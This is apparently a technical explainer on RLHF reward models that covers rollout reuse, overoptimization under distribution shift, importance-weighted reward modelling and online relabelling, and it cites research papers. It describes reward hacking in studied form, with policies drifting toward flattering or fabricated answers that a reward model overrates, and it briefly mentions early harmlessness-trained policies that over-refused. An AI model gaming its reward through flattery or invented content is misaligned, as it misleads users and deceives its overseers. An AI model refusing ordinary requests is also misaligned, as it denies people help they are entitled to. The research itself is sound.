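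Two groups of labellers could agree on every comparison in a dataset even if one group enjoys flattery and the other hates it, provided the dataset contains no flattering responses. Their labels would produce the same reward model, so each of the policy's rollouts would get the same score whichever group had done the labelling. Nobody could tell the groups apart from the stored scores, however many there were. A single comparison between A and C from a real labeller would provide at least some evidence. This argument follows from how the pipeline works and needs no experiment.

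Stored scores also preserve the reward model's mistakes. If C's score of 2 is wrong, saving twenty more Cs with that score repeats the mistake twenty times.

Further computation can still be useful when it adds no information about people, because a better method can get more out of existing labels. Li and colleagues, for example, used a model trained on their 12,000 critiques to supervise critiques on 48,000 other pairs that had only a preferred response marked. All of the model's information about people's reasons still came from those 12,000 critiques.

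It also applies only to the score. The text of a rollout shows what the policy now writes, which nobody could have learned from the original comparisons. If a fifth of the new responses are flattering, that is a good reason to show some of them to labellers, which is possible only if the text was stored.

When a task has an outside check, such as a program that runs the policy's code or a web search by an agent, the result can depend on more than the text and the reward model's weights. A stored result may then record an event that no one can recreate exactly. Ordinary RLHF has no such events, because adding a token to a text has a known result and, as Yang and colleagues point out, all the randomness lies in the policy's own choices.

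### What can be recomputed

If developers keep the text and the reward model, they can recompute the score with one more pass through the model, so storing it is only a convenience. Once they train a new reward model, the old scores are out of date and they have to rescore the text anyway.

This is a good reason not to value the scores highly, but it doesn't justify discarding the responses. Rescoring can also take a lot of computation. Li and colleagues' reward model compares two responses at a time, so they ran a tournament among the eight responses to each question, eliminating each response after two losses. The winner got a reward of 1, the last-placed response got 0, and the others got values in between. Each tournament took 14 or 15 comparisons, for a total of at least 90,000 over the whole run, and the reward model wrote a critique for each comparison. A response's reward also depends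 on the other seven, so if a developer put the response in a new group, its old reward would mean little, however good the reward model was.

The probabilities from step 2 are the hardest thing to replace. Calculating an importance weight requires the probability of the response under the policy that generated it. If the program didn't save the step 2 probabilities and the developers have since overwritten that policy's weights, nobody can recover those probabilities. Saving them takes only one number per token, so a developer who might want to reuse rollouts has good reason to do so.

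### Whether fresh rollouts are cheap

The remaining reason is that human labels are much slower and more expensive to collect than rollouts, so it seems natural to waste rollouts rather than labels.

The policy's outputs take up little disk space, so storage isn't the reason they are dropped. If InstructGPT's 256,000 rollouts had each been 1,000 tokens long, they would have taken up about 2 gigabytes, including their probabilities. Most of the compute goes to generating responses and updating the policy on them.

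A stored rollout can replace a fresh rollout but not a human comparison, because a reward-model score contains no new human judgement. The price of human labels is therefore irrelevant to whether stored rollouts should be reused. That depends on whether the compute saved by not generating new responses is worth the accuracy lost by reusing old ones.

The compute needed to generate outputs depends on the task, and for some tasks it has grown a lot. In an earlier stage of the Rufus-Air project, the policy learned to answer difficult questions by searching the web. It could make up to 100 calls to search engines and other tools for each question, and each attempt was 30,000 to 100,000 tokens long. A batch of 512 attempts therefore contained roughly 15 to 50 million tokens, which were used for two updates. This stage wasn't RLHF, because a language model graded the final answers against known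 ones, but it used the same kind of training loop and also discarded its rollouts.

Some rollouts don't contribute to even one update. If every response in a GRPO group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. When the team tried its search questions on the starting policy eight times each, the policy always succeeded on 31% of them and never succeeded on 16%. The team removed both sets of questions before training, which saved later rollouts but required generating the test rollouts first.

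Two of the four reasons for dropping rollouts are mathematical. The gradient is an average over the current policy's responses, so old responses need a correction, and a reward model's scores can't add information beyond what its human labels already contain. The other two reasons, that scores are easy to recompute and new responses are easy to generate, were strong for short replies and a reward model that returned a single number. They are weaker when a response takes a hundred tool calls or scoring requires a tournament between responses. This makes it more attractive to correct and reuse old rollouts for training the policy, but the reward model can still learn more about people's preferences only from more human judgement.

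## What goes wrong when the policy leaves the labelled responses behind

The reward model in the Great Wall example gives the flattering answer C a score of 2. Suppose C's true score is −1, and the scores of 1 for the plain answer A and 0 for the padded answer B are correct. The mistake matters more as training makes C more common.

Distribution shift is the difference between the responses a reward model was trained on and those it now scores. It can lead to overoptimization, which is training the policy past the point where a higher reward-model score indicates a better response.

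### The example with true scores

Training settles where score minus penalty is the same for every response. Rearranging that condition gives the policy it settles on:

π(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

Each response's old probability grows or shrinks according to the response's score. Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The smaller β is, the further the policy moves.

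| Policy | A | B | C | Average learned score | Average true score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| β = 1 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 1.33 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3.00 |

With a strong penalty, training raises the true score, because cutting some padding raises it more than the extra flattery lowers it. At β = 1 the true score is back where it started, and at β = 0.5 it has dropped to 0.14. The learned score rises all the way down the table, so a developer who watched only that score would see nothing wrong. If the reward model had scored C correctly, the policy at β = 0.5 would write A 89% of the time.

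The reward model is the same in every row. It ranks A and B correctly but gets both pairs that include C wrong. It therefore picks the better response in 83% of pairs of different responses from the starting policy, but in only 13% of such pairs from the β = 0.5 policy.

The same thing can happen without any change to the policy. A developer who samples ten responses from the starting policy and keeps the highest-scoring one will get C 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

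### Gold models and fitted curves

Measuring this with people would take a huge number of labels, because they would have to judge the policy again at every stage of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels, and then trained policies on the smaller models' scores. They could check the policies' gold scores as often as they liked.

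The gold score first rose and then fell as training continued. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted two formulas:

- reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)
- picking the best of n responses: gain in gold score = d × (a − b × d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its data, and a larger b means an earlier and steeper fall. In the reinforcement learning formula, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), so a modest reduction in b can allow much more training before the curve starts to fall. The curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The formula probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula passed a harder test, because Gao and colleagues chose it using results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

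Larger reward models had a smaller b. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes through the same comparisons gave no improvement over one pass, but four times as many comparisons helped a lot. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

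In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

Gao and colleagues blame the fall in gold score mainly on responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data but stop being better beyond some length that the data never reached. They reason that ordinary random error would not cause a fall. If the learned score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, the gold score would still rise by half a point on average for each extra point of learned score. Their explanation is an inference, since noise with a different distribution could also cause a fall.

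One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given ten responses, a small reward model picked the correct one, "A sponge". Given a hundred, it picked a muddled answer about a tornado, which it scored far higher than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but the gold model scored far lower (−0.34 against 0.48). Given 30,000, it picked a pothole, which both models scored higher than the sponge. The gold model's scores for riddles are therefore questionable too, and the experiment can't detect mistakes that both models make.

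Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The highest gold score each reward model could achieve grew roughly with the square root of ln M, which increases by only 40% over that range. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but straight-line growth fitted badly. Their theory suggests that developers should let the permitted KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They tested this by selecting or reweighting responses from a fixed policy, not by training one. The theory also assumes that the pairs to label are chosen without using earlier results.

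Methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods.

### Checks against people and on unusual responses

In *It Takes Two* (2024), Lu, Shen and colleagues trained policies and reward models on data from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Their best reward model did well on held-back comparisons from the dataset. But when people chose between two policies' answers to the same 1,000 questions, the reward model disagreed with their choices on about 40% of the pairs, while random guessing would disagree on 50%.

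Some of this is probably ordinary disagreement, since labellers in the Reddit summarisation project disagreed with each other on 28% of comparisons. But these policies had only been through supervised training, so a reward model can misjudge a policy's responses before reinforcement learning begins. When Lu and colleagues removed the questions on which the reward model and people disagreed, the policy they trained on the rest did better than one trained on the full set.

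The prompts can shift as well as the responses. In the PPO experiments in *RewardBench 2* (2025), results dropped significantly when the reward model had trained on a different mix of prompts than the policy or had started from a different base model, even when the reward model scored well on the benchmark.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied how a reward model they designed represents responses internally. Responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model's weaknesses were far from the supervised model's responses in that representation, while the trained policy's normal responses stayed close. The pattern held across four language models and 15 datasets. It suggests that some ways of moving away from the starting policy are much more dangerous than others, a difference that the KL penalty does not account for.

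### Why unlimited labels may not be enough

More labels on the starting policy's responses would reduce the reward model's errors from limited data, but Ackermann and colleagues argue that even an unlimited number might leave it wrong about a later policy's responses.

An estimate is consistent if it converges to the right answer as the data grow. Standard training estimates the reward model with the lowest average loss on the starting policy's pairs. For a later policy, the right reward model is the one with the lowest average loss on that policy's own pairs. If the two models differ, training on more data from the starting policy converges to the wrong one. The policy gradient is calculated from the reward model's scores, so in general its estimate becomes inconsistent too.

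The argument depends on misspecification, meaning that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces people's preferences exactly. If a reward model could store a separate score for every response, unlimited labels would teach it that C is worth −1, whichever policy wrote the pairs. The starting policy would rarely produce C, but unlimited data would still include unlimited examples of it.

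Now suppose the reward model can measure only how closely a response sticks to the user's remark. B digresses into history and rates 0, A rates 1, and C, which also praises the remark, rates 2. Training can adjust only the weight on this feature. Labels on A and B alone would give it a weight of 1, which reproduces the mistaken scores in the example. Unlimited labels on all the starting policy's pairs would lower the weight to 0.39, but it would stay positive because most of the informative pairs compare A with B. If the same people judged pairs from the β = 0.5 policy instead, the best weight would be −1.14. The reward model would then correctly rank C below A but wrongly rank B above A.

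A real reward model can measure far more than one feature, so its trade-offs should be less drastic. Ackermann and colleagues assume only that the reward model can't match human preferences perfectly.

### Reweighting the old labels

To fit the reward model to the later policy, developers could ask people to judge its responses. Ackermann and colleagues propose a cheaper method, off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM), which reuses the existing labels. It multiplies the usual loss for each label by an importance weight:

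w(y₁, y₂) = π(y₁ | x) π(y₂ | x) / ( ρ(y₁ | x) ρ(y₂ | x) )

Here ρ is the policy that generated the labelled pair and π is the current policy. The labeller's choice doesn't affect the weight, assuming people would judge a given pair the same way whichever policy generated it.

Under the β = 0.5 policy, A is 1.07 times as likely as before and C is 7.9 times as likely, so a pair of A and C gets a weight of about 8.5. B is only 0.15 times as likely as before, so a pair of A and B gets a weight of about 0.16.

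A thousand pairs from the starting policy include 450 comparisons of A with B, 50 of A with C and 45 of B with C. Reweighting makes these count as 70, 427 and 52, the proportions the later policy would have produced. The 50 labels comparing A with C now provide 78% of the total weight, and one careless label among them counts as much as 55 labels comparing A with B. All 545 labels are equivalent to about 81 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula for effective sample size (the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares).

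Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper bound on the reward model's error that is proportional to the largest weight. The part of the bound due to random sampling is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so offsetting a tenfold increase in the largest weight takes a hundred times as many labels. Long responses make this much worse. A pair of 200-token responses like the one in the first section would get a weight of about 53.

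To control the noise, the researchers replaced the old policy's probability in the denominator of the weights with a mixture of 90% old and 10% new, then raised the resulting ratio to the power 0.001. Both changes add some bias.

Ideally, they would retrain the reward model after every update to the policy, but that would take far too much computing. They did it every 100,000 rollouts instead. At the start of each new round, they:

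1. calculated new weights for the old labels and retrained the reward model;
2. made the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, because the new reward model should be most accurate near that policy;
3. reset the value function, which had learned to predict the old reward model's scores.

Retraining more often gave worse results, possibly because the new value function is inaccurate at first.

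### Results on summaries and chatbot answers

The experiments used the TL;DR Reddit summarisation task and a version of the AlpacaFarm chatbot dataset limited to short texts. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled about 278,000 pairs and judged the final policies. The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold model preferred to the dataset's reference response.

| Task and policy | Standard training | OCRM, two rounds | OCRM, three rounds |
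|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

OCRM did better in every row, with much larger gains on summaries than on chatbot answers. The first row averages three runs and the others come from one run each, so the AlpacaFarm differences of two to four points are weak evidence. The biggest gain, for Pythia 2.8B, is over a baseline that did worse than the 1B model's baseline.

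On TL;DR, the researchers also replaced the gold model with GPT-4.1 nano for both labelling and judging. The win rate rose from 57.0% with standard training to 70.4% after three rounds. In a separate run with the gold model, a fourth round raised the win rate from 71.7% to 74.4%, and a fifth raised it only to 74.9%. Three rounds took only 19% longer than standard training (653 minutes compared with 549), because generating rollouts takes much longer than retraining the reward model.

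### How much the weights contribute

These results don't show that the importance weights caused the improvement, since each round also changes the KL reference. In one TL;DR run, standard PPO reached 59.6%, and PPO with the new reference but the original reward model reached 67.5%. OCRM reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three, so about two-thirds of the three-round gain was possible without changing the reward model. Weakening the KL penalty in standard PPO also helped, but no setting tested matched OCRM.

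Raising the ratio to the power 0.001 also left the weights almost equal. The mixture in the denominator limits the ratio to 10, so the largest possible weight was about 1.002, and a pair that had become a billion times less likely would keep 98% of its weight. The researchers suggest that this flattening roughly averages the ratio over a response's tokens, but for their 106-token chatbot answers that would take a power closer to 0.01. They tested powers from 0.001 to 0.03 and got win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no clear trend. Their ablations don't include a reward model retrained with equal weights, so some of the extra gain might come from using a freshly trained reward model.

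Better evidence for the weights comes from a small demonstration in which each response was a pair of numbers. The reward model had only four hidden units, too few to fit the true reward everywhere, and the researchers did not flatten the weights. Standard PPO improved at first and then got worse, while OCRM came close to the best possible policy in three rounds.

It's uncertain how far this carries over to large networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weights affect deep networks early in training, but that the effect fades over repeated passes if the network can classify all its training data correctly. Such a network can push every example's loss towards zero, whatever the weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained this theoretically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. A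 reward model trained for only one pass through its labels, as InstructGPT's was, may finish training before the effect has faded.

OCRM also requires the probability of each labelled response under the policy that generated it. Developers can calculate this if they kept the policy, but not if the response came from a closed model or a person. Human-written responses were common in the original summarisation project.

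### Responses that nobody labelled

Suppose the policy starts to write a fourth answer, D, during training. D is correct but supports its claim with an invented quotation from an astronaut. The starting policy would have written D once in a million responses, so a dataset of 1,000 labelled pairs (2,000 responses) sampled from it would have about a 99.8% chance of containing no D.

If the later policy writes D 30% of the time, a label comparing D with another response would get a weight in the hundreds of thousands, but the dataset almost certainly contains no such label. The weighted loss is still correct on average over all possible datasets, because the few that contain D would give it an enormous weight. This doesn't help a developer whose dataset is among the 998 in 1,000 without D. The score for D would then depend on how the reward model generalises from the other responses, and reweighting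 the labels on A, B and C can't show whether people mind the invented quotation in D.

The average of the unflattened weights can sometimes reveal the gap. It should be 1, but here it would be about 0.49, because pairs without a D make up only 49% (0.7²) of the pairs the later policy would write. With long responses, the weights vary so much that their average is unreliable.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a bound on the error from distribution shift that depends on two separate factors: how well the reward model fits its training data and how well those data cover the policy's responses. A developer can improve the fit with more labels of the same kind, and the coverage with labels on responses closer to the policy's own. The analysis doesn't address how to divide a labelling budget between these two kinds of label.

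## Updating the reward model on the policy's current outputs

The most direct way to learn what people think of the policy's new responses is to ask them to compare some. In the Great Wall example, 1,000 pairs from the starting policy include 50 comparisons of the plain answer A with the flattering answer C, while 100 pairs from the β = 0.5 policy would include about 43. If people's choices follow the true scores, about 38 of those 43 labels will favour A, although the reward model still ranks C first.

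Developers have collected labels like these since the early work on games and robots. Because labelling is slow and expensive, researchers have also looked for ways to update the reward model on new responses without having people label them.

### Collecting comparisons while the policy trains

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained policies to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and picked the better clip in each pair. Three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted and learned from the reward model's scores, a program picked pairs of clips from that behaviour and sent them to a person, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far.

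People labelled less than 1% of the policy's behaviour. Each comparison took them three to five seconds, and each task took between 30 minutes and five hours in total. With 700 labels, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's real reward. The Atari results, with 5,500 labels, were more mixed. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for the same run cost about $25. These prices don't apply to language models, because people take much longer to read and compare two long answers.

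Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the labels at the beginning of training. The policies did badly, and careless labellers can't explain this because the labels were synthetic, calculated from each task's true reward. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same volley going indefinitely. The researchers explain that the situations the policy encountered changed as it trained, so the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses most of its points, so clips of its play probably show many points lost and very few won.

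A language model starts from a much better position because it can already write sensible responses before reinforcement learning begins, and the KL penalty keeps it fairly close to that starting behaviour. The Pong result is therefore stronger evidence about games than about chatbots, though Ziegler and colleagues also found that labelling during training helped their policies summarise.

Christiano and colleagues collected labels at a rate inversely proportional to the time already spent training, so the second million steps got as many labels as the third and fourth million together. The reward model needs many labels early on, because a policy can learn bad habits from a poor reward model, and some later to cover new behaviour. The contractors didn't always keep to this schedule. One contractor's uneven labelling caused irregular progress on a robot task, and the researchers suspect that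 uneven labelling also hurt some of the Atari results by concentrating labels on a narrow range of situations.

### Weekly rounds with a chatbot

At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the idea to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. The researchers updated the reward model and the policy roughly once a week:

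1. They trained the best policy they could and gave it to the crowdworkers.
2. They added the new comparisons to all the old ones.
3. They trained a new reward model on the combined data, then a new policy on its scores, and started again.

They called this "online" training, although they trained new models in every round instead of continuing to train the old ones.

The researchers found that their reward models were less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of labelled responses of that quality. In one test, they split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy on one model's scores and used the other to check the policy. The two models gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training scored the policy higher than the other did. A policy trained to score highly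 should write the kind of response the data lacked, and labelling those responses should make the next reward model more reliable.

The new comparisons were harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of held-out comparisons of responses from the initial models, 70% for responses that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and 67% for responses from the weekly policies. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that good responses are harder to tell apart.

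Crowdworkers clearly preferred the weekly policies to one trained only on the original comparisons, but the weekly policies had about 20% more data and better training settings. To control for these differences, the researchers trained two reward models for helpfulness on about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons from the initial models, and the other used an even mix from the initial models, the best-of-several responses and the weekly policies. They trained a policy on each reward model with the same settings, and crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy whose reward model had used the mixed data.

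This shows that the gain didn't come from having more labels, but it's unclear how much came from labelling the current policy's responses. Only a third of the mixture came from the weekly policies, and another third came from best-of-several selection. The two runs also used different prompts for reinforcement learning, because each run's prompts came largely from its own set of comparisons.

Weekly labels didn't completely solve the problem either. The policies improved a lot during each run, but crowdworkers' ratings still didn't match the reward model's predictions. Each new reward model learns from previous policies' responses, and the new policy's responses start to differ from those as soon as its training begins.

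The usefulness of fresh labels also depends on the question people are asked. For harmlessness, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and choose the more harmful of its two responses. This exposed the model's weaknesses and produced data about what to avoid, but very little about how to answer a harmful request well. Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any distress. More comparisons of the same kind might not have helped, because a flat refusal is easy to learn and hard to improve on when only harmlessness is judged. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask crowdworkers for the best response in future.

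The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls repeated labelling effective but expensive and time-consuming. Companies have used it anyway, including Meta, whose Llama 2 team worked in repeated rounds (described in a later section).

### How often to relabel

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes a trade-off in how often developers collect new labels. Collecting them too often wastes information in the labels, because the policy has barely changed since the last batch and could have trained for longer on the existing reward model, but if developers wait too long, the policy produces responses that the reward model can't score reliably.

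Fewer rounds are also more practical, because training may have to wait for the labellers and each new reward model leaves the value function out of date.

Without labels on the policy's current responses, it's hard to tell when a new round is due. Casper and colleagues suggest watching the KL divergence or training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree. Both take little work, but both can miss the problem. The divergence measures the size of a change but not whether people would like it. Reward models trained on the same comparisons can agree because they share a mistake. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and showed people the clips on which the models disagreed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

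A small batch of labels would answer this more directly. In the Great Wall example, about 55 of every 100 pairs from the β = 0.5 policy contain two different responses. The reward model's preference would match a labeller's on about 12 of those 55, or 21%, compared with 64% of such pairs from the starting policy. A drop that large would be obvious from 55 labels, far too few to train a new reward model from scratch. Real drops are usually smaller and need more labels to detect.

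### A policy that no longer varies its responses

A drawback of having people label the policy's own responses, rather than a fixed dataset, is that the reward model influences which responses they see. Casper and colleagues point out that features the reward model overrates become more common in the new data, while features it underrates disappear. The reward model's errors can then build up, and they are difficult to correct once the policy has stopped producing varied responses.

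Overrated responses are easier to correct than underrated ones. Training makes C more common, so labellers see plenty of it and can mark it down. The more the reward model underrates a response, the less often the policy writes it, and the fewer chances labellers have to correct its score. If the reward model had also underrated the plain answer A, giving it −1 instead of 1, the β = 0.5 policy would write A only 2% of the time. A thousand of its pairs would include about 41 comparisons of A with something else, while a thousand pairs from the starting policy would include 500.

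In the extreme case, training without a penalty produces a policy that always writes C, so every pair contains the same response twice. A real policy would still vary its wording, so labellers would choose between two flattering, wrong answers. The reward model might learn something about style from their labels, but the labels would contain no evidence that people prefer an honest answer.

Bai and colleagues worried about this too, since reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied. They gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once, taken from different points in training and different weekly rounds. Keeping the old comparisons also helps, because they include responses that the current policy no longer produces. Developers could also pair a response from the current policy with one from the reference model. In the example, this would put C next to A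 or B in 95% of the pairs that included a new C.

### Letting the reward model label new pairs

Some methods update the reward model without any new human labels. Off-policy corrected reward modeling, described in the previous section, reweights the old human labels but adds no new responses. The methods below train the reward model on the policy's current responses, so they need either another source of labels or a way to use the responses unlabeled.

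*West-of-N* (2024) describes a simple strategy called self-training. The policy generates two responses to a prompt, an existing preference model predicts which one people would prefer, and a new reward model trains on these predicted labels together with the human ones. Its training data therefore includes the kind of response it will have to score.

The Great Wall example shows the risk. The reward model scores C at 2 and A at 1, so it predicts that people would choose C 73% of the time. If the response with the higher score always gets the winning label, C wins every comparison with A. Each comparison pushes the scores further apart with a weight of 0.27, and no label narrows the gap. The new reward model becomes more confident in the same mistake. If the program instead drew the labels at random, giving C 73% of the wins, the pushes would cancel and the gap wouldn't change.

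Self-training can help when the existing reward model is mostly right, because the new reward model may learn to recognise good responses in styles that were rare in the human comparisons. But self-training does not reveal which of the existing model's labels are wrong.

### Treating agreement as a label

Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, look for better labels by comparing many responses to the same prompt. They first run ordinary RLHF. The trained policy then writes ten responses to each new prompt, and another language model groups the responses that mean the same thing. If the largest group contains at least half of the responses, its highest-scoring member becomes the preferred response and a random response from outside the group becomes the rejected one. The researchers add these pairs to the human comparisons, retrain the reward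 model, and train the policy again from the supervised model.

They tested the method on 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models. They checked the labels against the choices of a simulated annotator, a set of language models prompted to judge like people. The table compares four ways of labelling the policy's responses. The win rate is how often the simulated annotator preferred the final policy's response to one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

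| How the method labels a pair | Agreement with simulated annotator | Win rate of final policy |
|---|---|---|
| The policy judges two responses | 52% | 46.0% |
| The reward model ranks two responses | 56% | 48.9% |
| Largest group wins, all prompts | 55% | 48.7% |
| Largest group wins, only if it has half the responses | 59% | 50.2% |

Ordinary PPO had a win rate of 46.8%. The best labels were right only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This low accuracy is less of a concern because pairs from a trained policy are hard to judge, and even two human labellers in the Reddit summarisation project agreed on only 60% of them. But using the reward model itself to rank pairs also gave most of the improvement over PPO.

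With human labels and human judges, the win rate rose from 55.1% to 57.4%. On a benchmark of 805 prompts, that is about 19 more wins, a difference that could be due to chance. The PPO figures also came from the benchmark's original paper rather than from a new run alongside the method.

Agreement among the policy's responses is a reasonable sign of correctness when a question has one right answer and the policy's mistakes vary. It provides little information about responses to open-ended requests. The method accepted a question about why the sky is blue but rejected a request for a five-word sentence about the user's day, because the largest group of agreeing responses contained only four of the ten.

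Reinforcement learning also changes which response the policy writes most often. At β = 0.5, the policy in the example writes A more often than C, so the largest group would usually be right. At β = 0.3, it would write C 73% of the time, so C would usually form the largest group and the method would label flattery as preferred. The policy writes C so often only because the reward model overrates it, so the label would repeat the reward model's mistake.

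Lang and colleagues also tried a version without labels. It treats two responses to the same prompt, such as A and C, as two views of the same content, and trains the reward model to keep what they have in common in its internal representation. This is an odd fit for a reward model, whose purpose is to tell such responses apart. The human comparisons in the training data counteract this by training it to separate good responses from bad ones. This version reached a win rate of 49.1%, better than PPO but slightly worse than the version with labels.

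### Making old and new responses look alike

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, change how the reward model represents responses instead of collecting new human labels. Their method, DIAL, uses labelled comparisons from one source and unlabelled responses from another. The network has one output for the usual score, which is trained on the human comparisons, and another, called the critic, which is trained to tell labelled and unlabelled responses apart. The rest of the network is trained to prevent the critic from doing so. If this succeeds, the labelled and unlabelled responses have much the same internal representations, and the scoring rule learned from the human labels should apply to both.

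The researchers prove a bound of this form:

error on new responses ≤ error on labelled responses + (K/2) × distance between the two sets

Here K limits how fast the reward model's score can change as a response changes, and the distance measures how much one set of responses would have to change to match the other. Training brings the internal representations closer together but can't make the responses more alike.

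Most of the DIAL experiments involve other kinds of shift. For example, a reward model trained on English comparisons improved from 62.1% to 66.1% accuracy on Korean, Thai and Chinese ones. In another test, the model had to pick the odd item out of five foods. An ordinary reward model trained on one category learned to pick whatever didn't belong to that category. It often did no better than chance on other categories, while DIAL learned a rule that also worked on them.

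In an experiment on the shift that happens during RLHF, Wu and Choudhury used questions that might look harmful, which the policy should either answer or refuse. After each pass of PPO training, they sampled responses from the current policy and adapted the reward model to them. Across three runs, the policy learned faster and did better on held-out prompts than it did with a fixed reward model. But each response was either right or wrong about whether to refuse, so the result is weaker evidence about long answers, which can be good or bad in many ways.

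The method can also match responses wrongly. Wu and Choudhury warn that a network could align the two sets by a shortcut, such as treating the fruits in one task like the vegetables in another when their roles are reversed. In the Great Wall example, the critic could push the network to represent the new flattering responses like some of the old ones, but the unlabelled data doesn't determine whether those should be the good ones or the bad ones. If the network matches the flattering responses with the old good ones, the reward model will score flattery as highly as honesty.

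### Treating newer responses as better

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) updates the policy using the current reward model, then collects a response to each prompt from both the old and the updated policy. It labels the updated policy's response as preferred and trains the reward model on these pairs, along with pairs that the original reward model had ranked.

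One experiment started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and an existing reward model. When the reward model was updated along with the policy, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark judged by GPT-4, rose from 23.1% to 54.1% after two policy updates. With a fixed reward model, the win rate reached 47.2% after three. However, the policy with the updated reward model was already 4.8 points ahead after its first update, before the reward model had changed, so part of the final 6.9-point lead must come from something else, such as how the best version of the policy was selected during training.

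A cleaner test used the original and final reward models to train a different policy, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, in the same way. Its win rate was 42.0% with the original reward model and 46.8% with the final one. The reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers, rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. Almost all of that gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. Accuracy on safety didn't change, and accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly.

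So the updates helped, at least by these measures. But the labels still come from the old reward model, because the policy update made high-scoring responses more common. The formula for the policy that training settles on shows how closely the two are connected. A pair with a new response i and an old response j comes up with probability π(i)ρ(j), and the reverse pair with probability π(j)ρ(i). The first of these divided by the second is exp((r(i) − r(j))/β), so

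share of these labels that prefer i to j = σ( (r(i) − r(j)) / β )

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the old scores divided by β, so a reward model that fits these labels perfectly would relearn its old scores, scaled by 1/β. With β = 0.5, C's lead over A would grow from 1 point to 2, and 88% of the labels comparing them would favour C, even though people actually choose A 88% of the time.

Real training doesn't follow this calculation exactly, because Shi and colleagues don't train the policy all the way to that point, and what a network learns from one prompt affects its scores on others. Their results also suggest that the order of the responses helps. When they trained the reward model only on pairs that the original model had ranked, the policy's win rate fell by 6.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.5 points on Arena-Hard.

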